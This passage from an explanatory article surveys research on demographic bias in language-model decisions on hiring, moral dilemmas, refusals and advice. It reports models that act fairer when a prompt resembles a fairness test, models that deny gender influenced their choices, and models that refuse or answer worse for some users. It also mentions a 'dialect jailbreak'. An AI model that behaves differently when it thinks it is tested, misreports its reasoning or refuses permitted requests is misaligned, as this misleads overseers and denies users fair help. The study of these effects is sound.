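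Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They trained a search to find the part of a model's internal state that represents race, then replaced each applicant's values there with the average across applicants. This reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57%. The part they found using admissions decisions also helped reduce bias in hiring, but the remedy could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated race outright. The weaker result could be due to the different method or to the smaller models, which had 2 or 3 billion parameters, compared with 12 to 27 billion in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

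Another reason for caution is that a model may represent direct and indirect cues differently. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) examined three models reading toxic statements and clinical notes. When notes named a patient's race as Black, the models' internal representation corresponded to words such as "African" and "black", but when notes implied it through language or country of origin, the words included "Haiti" and "Caribbean". An edit to the model's representations based on one kind of cue could therefore miss the other. They also found race mixed with geography, language and culture across many internal units, and reversing the most relevant units left substantial bias. Removing more of this information could make a model worse at judging, for example, whether an applicant speaks the language a job requires.

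### Consulting a copy that has not seen the trait

People cannot forget an applicant's race once they know it, but a language model can write a version of the case without race and sex, send it to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer before giving its own. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding.

When the researchers supplied the answer from a correctly edited case, both models usually adopted it. Their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group and were closer to the truly blind answers than under any other remedy in the study.

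The models were less reliable when they had to do the whole procedure themselves. When told to ignore race and sex, Qwen2.5-7B consulted a copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 24% of the time. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or sex in its requests to the copy, but a third of those requests still contained "he" or "she", as did 78% of Qwen's. An employer could avoid these failures by having separate software edit each application and send only the edited version to the model.

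### Remedies when the proxy is hidden

Self-blinding removes only what someone knows to remove. Christian and Mazor took out stated race, stated sex and gendered pronouns. An application edited this way and given to a copy of the model would still name Morehouse College, and Karvonen and Marks showed with anonymous résumés that a college alone can shift decisions. Self-blinding is a more reliable form of fairness through unawareness, but redundant encoding limits it in the same way.

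A prompt can warn a language model against bias without listing the cues that cause it, but the model then has to detect and correct an influence that may never appear in its stated reasoning. Such warnings often fail even when the cue is a name that signals race, so there is little reason to rely on them for subtler cues.

Editing is more promising because one direction can cover cues nobody listed, as the college results show. But it requires access to the model's internal states, which model vendors usually do not give customers. It also works only if the cue affects the decision through the model's representation of the trait. If a model rejects people with employment gaps because it associates gaps with weak commitment, neutralising its representations of sex and disability could leave those rejections unchanged. An employer would have to compare outcomes between groups to discover the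 harm.

Most of these results come from older models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-3.5 is no longer available. The gaps may have changed in size or direction, so an employer would need to repeat the tests on its current model with its own prompts.

Training a model to reason does not necessarily reduce the number of biases it leaves out of its written reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a model built on the same base but not trained to reason, and found three such biases in each on the loan task. Paired tests still work when a model writes no reasoning, because they compare only its decisions.

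## Moral dilemmas and other value judgments by language models

A lender can eventually compare a language model's loan decisions with who repaid. Many value judgments, about who deserves help, blame or trust or which requests to refuse, can't be checked against an outcome in this way. Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records of how ill patients were to show that a health-care score was distorted, but no record can show whether a teacher ought to report a friend who bullies students.

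A paired test can still show that a cue changed the answer, but not which of the two answers was wrong or whether the cue should have mattered. Suppose a charity uses a model to award emergency grants, and the model gives less to applicants with long gaps in their work history. The gap could be a hidden proxy for disability, but it could also be evidence of need, in which case the model should have given more. People who disagree about whom the charity should help will also disagree about whether the model made a mistake.

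### A hundred dilemmas with identity stated or hidden

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested 14 models on 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher has seen a colleague and close friend bullying students and must either report it or stay silent. Three annotators almost always agreed on which option was better for the person described, in this case the bully, with an agreement score of 0.92, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much less on what the decision-maker should do, with scores of 0.32 to 0.36. The researchers therefore measured whether a model's decisions moved towards or away from the option that was better for the person described.

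Each model first decided without information about identity. In a second version, the prompt listed four people with their sex and racial, ethnic or religious group, and the researchers asked what to do if each of them in turn were the bully. In a third version, the model had to work out the same facts from a logic puzzle, with clues such as "C and D have the same gender" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

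Three measures compare these answers with the model's first decision:

- In favour: of the decisions that first went against the described person, the share that switch to the option better for that person.
- Against: of the decisions that first favoured the person, the share that switch away.
- Net: the first share minus the second.

Suppose a model first favours the person in 40 of 100 decisions.

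| | Switch in favour | Switch against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity stated | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0 |
| Identity in a puzzle | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | −5 points |

The actual results resembled this example. When hard puzzles replaced the labels, the average rate of switches against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points, while the rate of switches in favour rose by 0.9. These averages cover 13 models, because the fourteenth declined to answer most of the questions with labels. The models first favoured the described person in only about 35% of dilemmas, so the effect is small in absolute terms, at roughly 1.5 extra switches against the person and 0.6 in favour per 100 decisions.

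Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance". They think training has taught models to be fair when a prompt looks like a fairness test, and that an explicit label makes it look like one. They rule out mistakes in solving the puzzles as the explanation. On hard puzzles, 12 of the 13 models identified both traits at least 93% of the time, and the other did so 91% of the time. Nearly all the failures were unreadable answers, and counting only correct solutions left the net figures unchanged.

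However, the puzzles turned decisions against every group.

| Described person | Net, identity stated | Net, identity in a puzzle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +2.8 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Man | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Non-binary | +3.1 | −0.5 | −3.6 |
| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| White | +2.8 | −0.1 | −2.9 |

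Discrimination is a difference in treatment between groups, and most of those differences hardly changed. Women's advantage over men shrank from 2.3 points to 1.8. The clearest exception was Hispanic people's disadvantage compared with White people, which grew from 2.9 points to 5.0.

A decision against the described person is also not necessarily worse. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person is doing something wrong, and the annotators thought the right choice was the one that is worse for the person. A model that switches from staying silent to reporting the bully is counted as turning against him. So some of the 4.4-point rise may come from models moving towards the answer most people would give.

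### Whether solving a puzzle changes the decision

The shift varied widely between models. The net figure fell by 10.6 points for Qwen3 VL 8B, a small model, and by 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rose by 4.0 points for GPT-4o, 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.4 for Qwen3-235B.

A rival explanation is that solving any hard puzzle disturbs a model's next decision, whatever the puzzle is about. To test this, Shafiei and colleagues gave six models puzzles with the same structure but about people's favourite numbers and letters. They conveyed identity through first names instead, such as Jamal or Emily. In a separate test, they used names without any puzzle. The table shows the net figures.

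| Model | Identity stated | Identity in a puzzle | Names and an irrelevant puzzle | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.0 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −8.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +6.3 | −1.4 | −1.6 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | −5.0 | −16.0 | −14.4 | −22.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.8 | −10.2 | −5.8 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | +8.2 | +10.4 | −17.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | +7.6 | +1.5 | +10.1 | +9.4 |

In the first three models, which are small, the irrelevant puzzle reproduced 85% to 100% of the shift, so the rival explanation fits them well. In DeepSeek and Gemini, which are larger, it reproduced only 19% and 33%, and the researchers conclude that hiding the label caused most of the shift in those two.

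That conclusion doesn't follow, because the control hid the label too. If a missing label made DeepSeek and Gemini less fair, their results should also have shifted when they were given only names and an irrelevant puzzle, but they barely did. Perhaps names work like labels for these models, but neither explanation predicts that Gemini's net figure would fall by almost 29 points with names alone and recover almost completely when an irrelevant puzzle was added.

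Two further controls would help. One would add an irrelevant puzzle but keep the explicit labels, to show what effect the puzzle has on its own. The other would add an irrelevant puzzle and give no information about identity, to show whether puzzles make models harsher even when there is no group to discriminate against.

The results also depend on wording. When the researchers rephrased the question in three ways on 20 dilemmas, Gemini's net figure ranged from −24.8 to +7.4 and that of Gemma 2 9B from −29.7 to +13.4. The rate of switches against the person was higher than the rate in favour in 16 of 18 combinations of model and wording, but rephrasing could move the figures several times as far as hiding the label did on average. The direction of the effect of hiding the label was statistically consistent across models only for women (11 of 13 models, p = 0.022), and this result was no longer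 significant after a standard correction for testing eight groups.

### How a puzzle differs from a natural proxy

A puzzle of this kind is a poor substitute for a natural proxy. The prompt names the possible groups and instructs the model to work out who belongs to which, so it is plainly about race and sex, and the puzzle has one certain answer. When a shop asks about Saturday availability, nobody mentions religion. The answer makes a particular religion only more or less likely, and the shop also needs the information for a legitimate reason.

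First names are closer to a natural proxy than puzzles are. Compared with explicit labels, names moved eight of the 13 models against the described person and five in that person's favour. Only seven models moved in the same direction with names as with puzzles. GPT-4o, one of the other six, treated people better when a puzzle indicated their identity but worse when a name did. A model's puzzle score is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to names, and probably a worse one of how it will respond to subtler proxies.

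### Swapping the sexes of two roles

Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, tested seven models on the Realistic Value Decision Benchmark, a set of conflicts in which two people propose decisions that put different values first. For example, a head teacher might want to cancel a school trip for safety, while a colleague wants to go ahead for the sake of adventure. The scenarios, written in Chinese, cover citizenship, work, family and education. The researchers wrote five versions of each: one that doesn't state anyone's sex, one with two men, one with two women, and two with a man and a woman, who swap roles between versions. They also reversed the order of the proposals to cancel out any preference for the first or second option.

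Across all ten pairs of versions and all seven models, the decision changed in an average of 6.4% of cases. Swapping the man and the woman changed it most often, in 8.1% of cases. Changes were slightly more common when the stakes were extreme (6.8%, against 5.9% for ordinary stakes) and when the two values were close to each other. Gender seems to matter most when a model has no firm preference between the options. The models' overall ranking of values stayed largely the same.

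The researchers also asked each model whether gender had influenced its decision. They counted a denial when the decision changed after the swap and the model had answered "No Influence" for at least one of the two versions.

| Model | Decisions changed by the swap | Changes that favoured the woman's proposal | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 96.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 84.9% | 100% |
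| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| GLM4-9B | 5.7% | 85.9% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 68.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.9% | 77.6% | 4.9% |

The models lean only modestly towards the woman's proposal overall, though the lean looks enormous in the third column. Out of every 1,000 conflicts, each presented with the man and woman in both arrangements, Qwen3-14B makes the same decision both times in 906, and so supports the man's proposal once and the woman's once. In the other 94, it supports the same sex twice, nearly always the woman. Altogether, it supports the woman's proposal in 54.6% of its decisions. The other models range from 51.8% to 53.8%.

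The lean towards women is still good evidence that gender has an effect. The study has no control with a trivial edit, such as a change of hair colour, so some of the flips may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. But flips caused by that sensitivity should favour men about as often as women, and the observed flips favoured women more often in all seven models.

The denial rates are harder to interpret. A model is given only one version at a time, so it cannot detect that the other version would have changed its answer. The two Llama models have low denial rates because they chose "Indirect Influence" about 90% of the time. A model that always gave that answer would have a denial rate of zero, whatever had influenced its decisions. Measuring self-knowledge would require checking whether a model reports an influence more often when the swap changes its decision than when it doesn't.

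Because these prompts state each person's sex, the benchmark is better evidence about models' self-knowledge than about hidden proxies. Its results agree with those on hiring and lending, where models also left influential factors out of their reasoning. The question about gender doesn't seem to have caused the effect, since the share of decisions changed by the swap rose from 5.6% to 7.4% when Liu and colleagues removed the question for Qwen3-Max.

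Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) also used explicit cues in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. They wrote 26 variants of each of 550 sentences, changing only pronouns and demographic markers, and reported bias in six model families' judgments of fairness.

### Football teams, schooling and refusals

When a model refuses a request, it makes a value judgment about what the user should be allowed to know or do. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 a short biography of a user, followed by a request that the model refused only some of the time, such as a question about how people cheat on tests. The model refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5 percentage points for restricted information, 7 for right-wing political requests and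 10 for left-wing ones.

Team loyalty was partly a proxy for politics. GPT-3.5 refused right-wing requests from openly conservative users 44% of the time and from openly liberal users 76% of the time. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more GPT-3.5's refusals to users who said they supported that team resembled its refusals to open conservatives (correlation 0.42). Users probably wouldn't expect mentioning a football team to affect what a chatbot will discuss. Politics can't explain the result for Chargers fans, however, because they got more refusals on both left-wing and right-wing requests.

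GPT-3.5 itself wrote the biographies, five for each team. Two sets of biographies for the same racial group sometimes produced significantly different refusal rates for restricted information, so the 5-point difference in those rates could come from details other than the team. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested language models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when a biography described the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than usual.

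In some refusals, Claude cited "the background you shared", so the biography's influence was not always hidden. Many of the biographies were caricatures written by a language model, which may have exaggerated the results. Still, schooling and fluency can be proxies for national origin, and a user may reveal either without meaning to.

### Later tests of how users write

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how language models respond when users state their identity and when they write in a dialect. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete sentences about gender, race, politics and religion. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the prompt began "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" than when "White" replaced "Black". Refusals were rare when the prompt had no such introduction and the instruction was in African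 American English or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak".

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that most of the difference came from the user introducing himself as Black. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals cited a policy or declined outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 prompts in each condition, Gemma evaded 630 when the user said he was Black, 116 with the AAE instruction and 95 with a plain instruction in standard English. AAE therefore didn't reduce evasions compared with standard English, although Singlish did, to 16. In this experiment, stating an identity blocked more answers than hinting at it, the opposite of what Shafiei and colleagues would predict.

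Real conversations offer more natural cues about a user's identity. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put 8,011 earlier chats by 1,396 people before new questions about medicine, law, benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. The answers should not have depended on who was asking. For just under half of the medical questions, Llama 3 gave significantly different answers after chats with Black users than after chats with White users.

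Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both generally more likely to advise most non-White groups than White users to see a doctor, but less likely to advise older people to do so. The largest difference in salary recommendations was little more than $400. The researchers picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the results probably overstate how often answers to ordinary questions would change. The chats could contain direct statements of identity. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so race is hard to separate from region.

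Tonneau and colleagues used the same collection of questions and some of the same chats, and found that names and earlier chats generally produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, including in advice on whether to see a doctor. Labels and dialect produced differences more often. The two studies are compatible, since differences on individual questions can cancel out in an average, and large samples can make very small differences statistically significant. Their medical results don't show how models would perform in triage, because deciding whether one person should see a doctor is easier than deciding which of several patients should go first, where helping one means making another wait.

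The newest evidence suggests that requests in less fluent English consistently get modestly worse answers from language models. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 versions to 34 models. Each version had a fluency rating from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, such as vocabulary and organisation. Each extra point on a dimension improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the worst level to the best on one dimension added at most about 0.4. Models reproduced weak organisation and vocabulary in their answers, but not spelling mistakes.

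This could happen without any judgment about the user. A vague request gives a model less information, and the translations probably lost some detail, since human raters gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55). But even if the models assume nothing about the writer, less fluent speakers, many of whom are immigrants, still get worse help.

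### An experiment that could settle the question

These studies show that information about identity can change a model's value judgments even when it should be irrelevant. The evidence that hidden cues are more harmful than stated ones is weaker and conflicting. None of the studies tests moral judgments with the kinds of proxies that cause problems in hiring or insurance, such as an applicant's availability or address.

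*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaces labels and names with observable characteristics, such as "Person A has wrinkles" for age, in questions that test whether models rely on stereotypes. Researchers could do the same with moral dilemmas, provided they can separate the trait from everything else the cue conveys.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about when to inspect a flat, and a model must decide which of them is being unreasonable. In one version, the tenant is never free between Friday evening and Saturday night, which hints that they observe the Sabbath. In the other, the tenant is never free between Wednesday evening and Thursday night. The model's answers might differ only because weekends are more convenient for landlords. Researchers could therefore repeat both versions but give the tenant an ordinary reason, such as a weekly sports commitment, which makes the religious explanation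 unlikely. The following figures are invented.

| Answers that side with the tenant | Friday–Saturday | Wednesday–Thursday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| Sports commitment | 52% | 56% | −4 points |

The convenience of weekends would explain 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 would be evidence that the hint of religion counted against the tenant, even though no one had mentioned religion and the model's stated reasons might not include it.

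A version that states the tenant's religion would show whether an explicit label protects people. It should not mention that the tenant keeps the Sabbath, because a religious duty is a reason for being unavailable that the model ought to consider. The researchers would also need several cues for each trait, several wordings of each question and a trivial edit for comparison, because models' answers change easily.

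The experiment would have to be large. If a cue changed 8% of decisions and 60% of those changes went against the tenant, it would take about 1,200 scenarios for the expected result to be significant at the usual 5% level in McNemar's test. Comparing the two differences in the table would take more scenarios.
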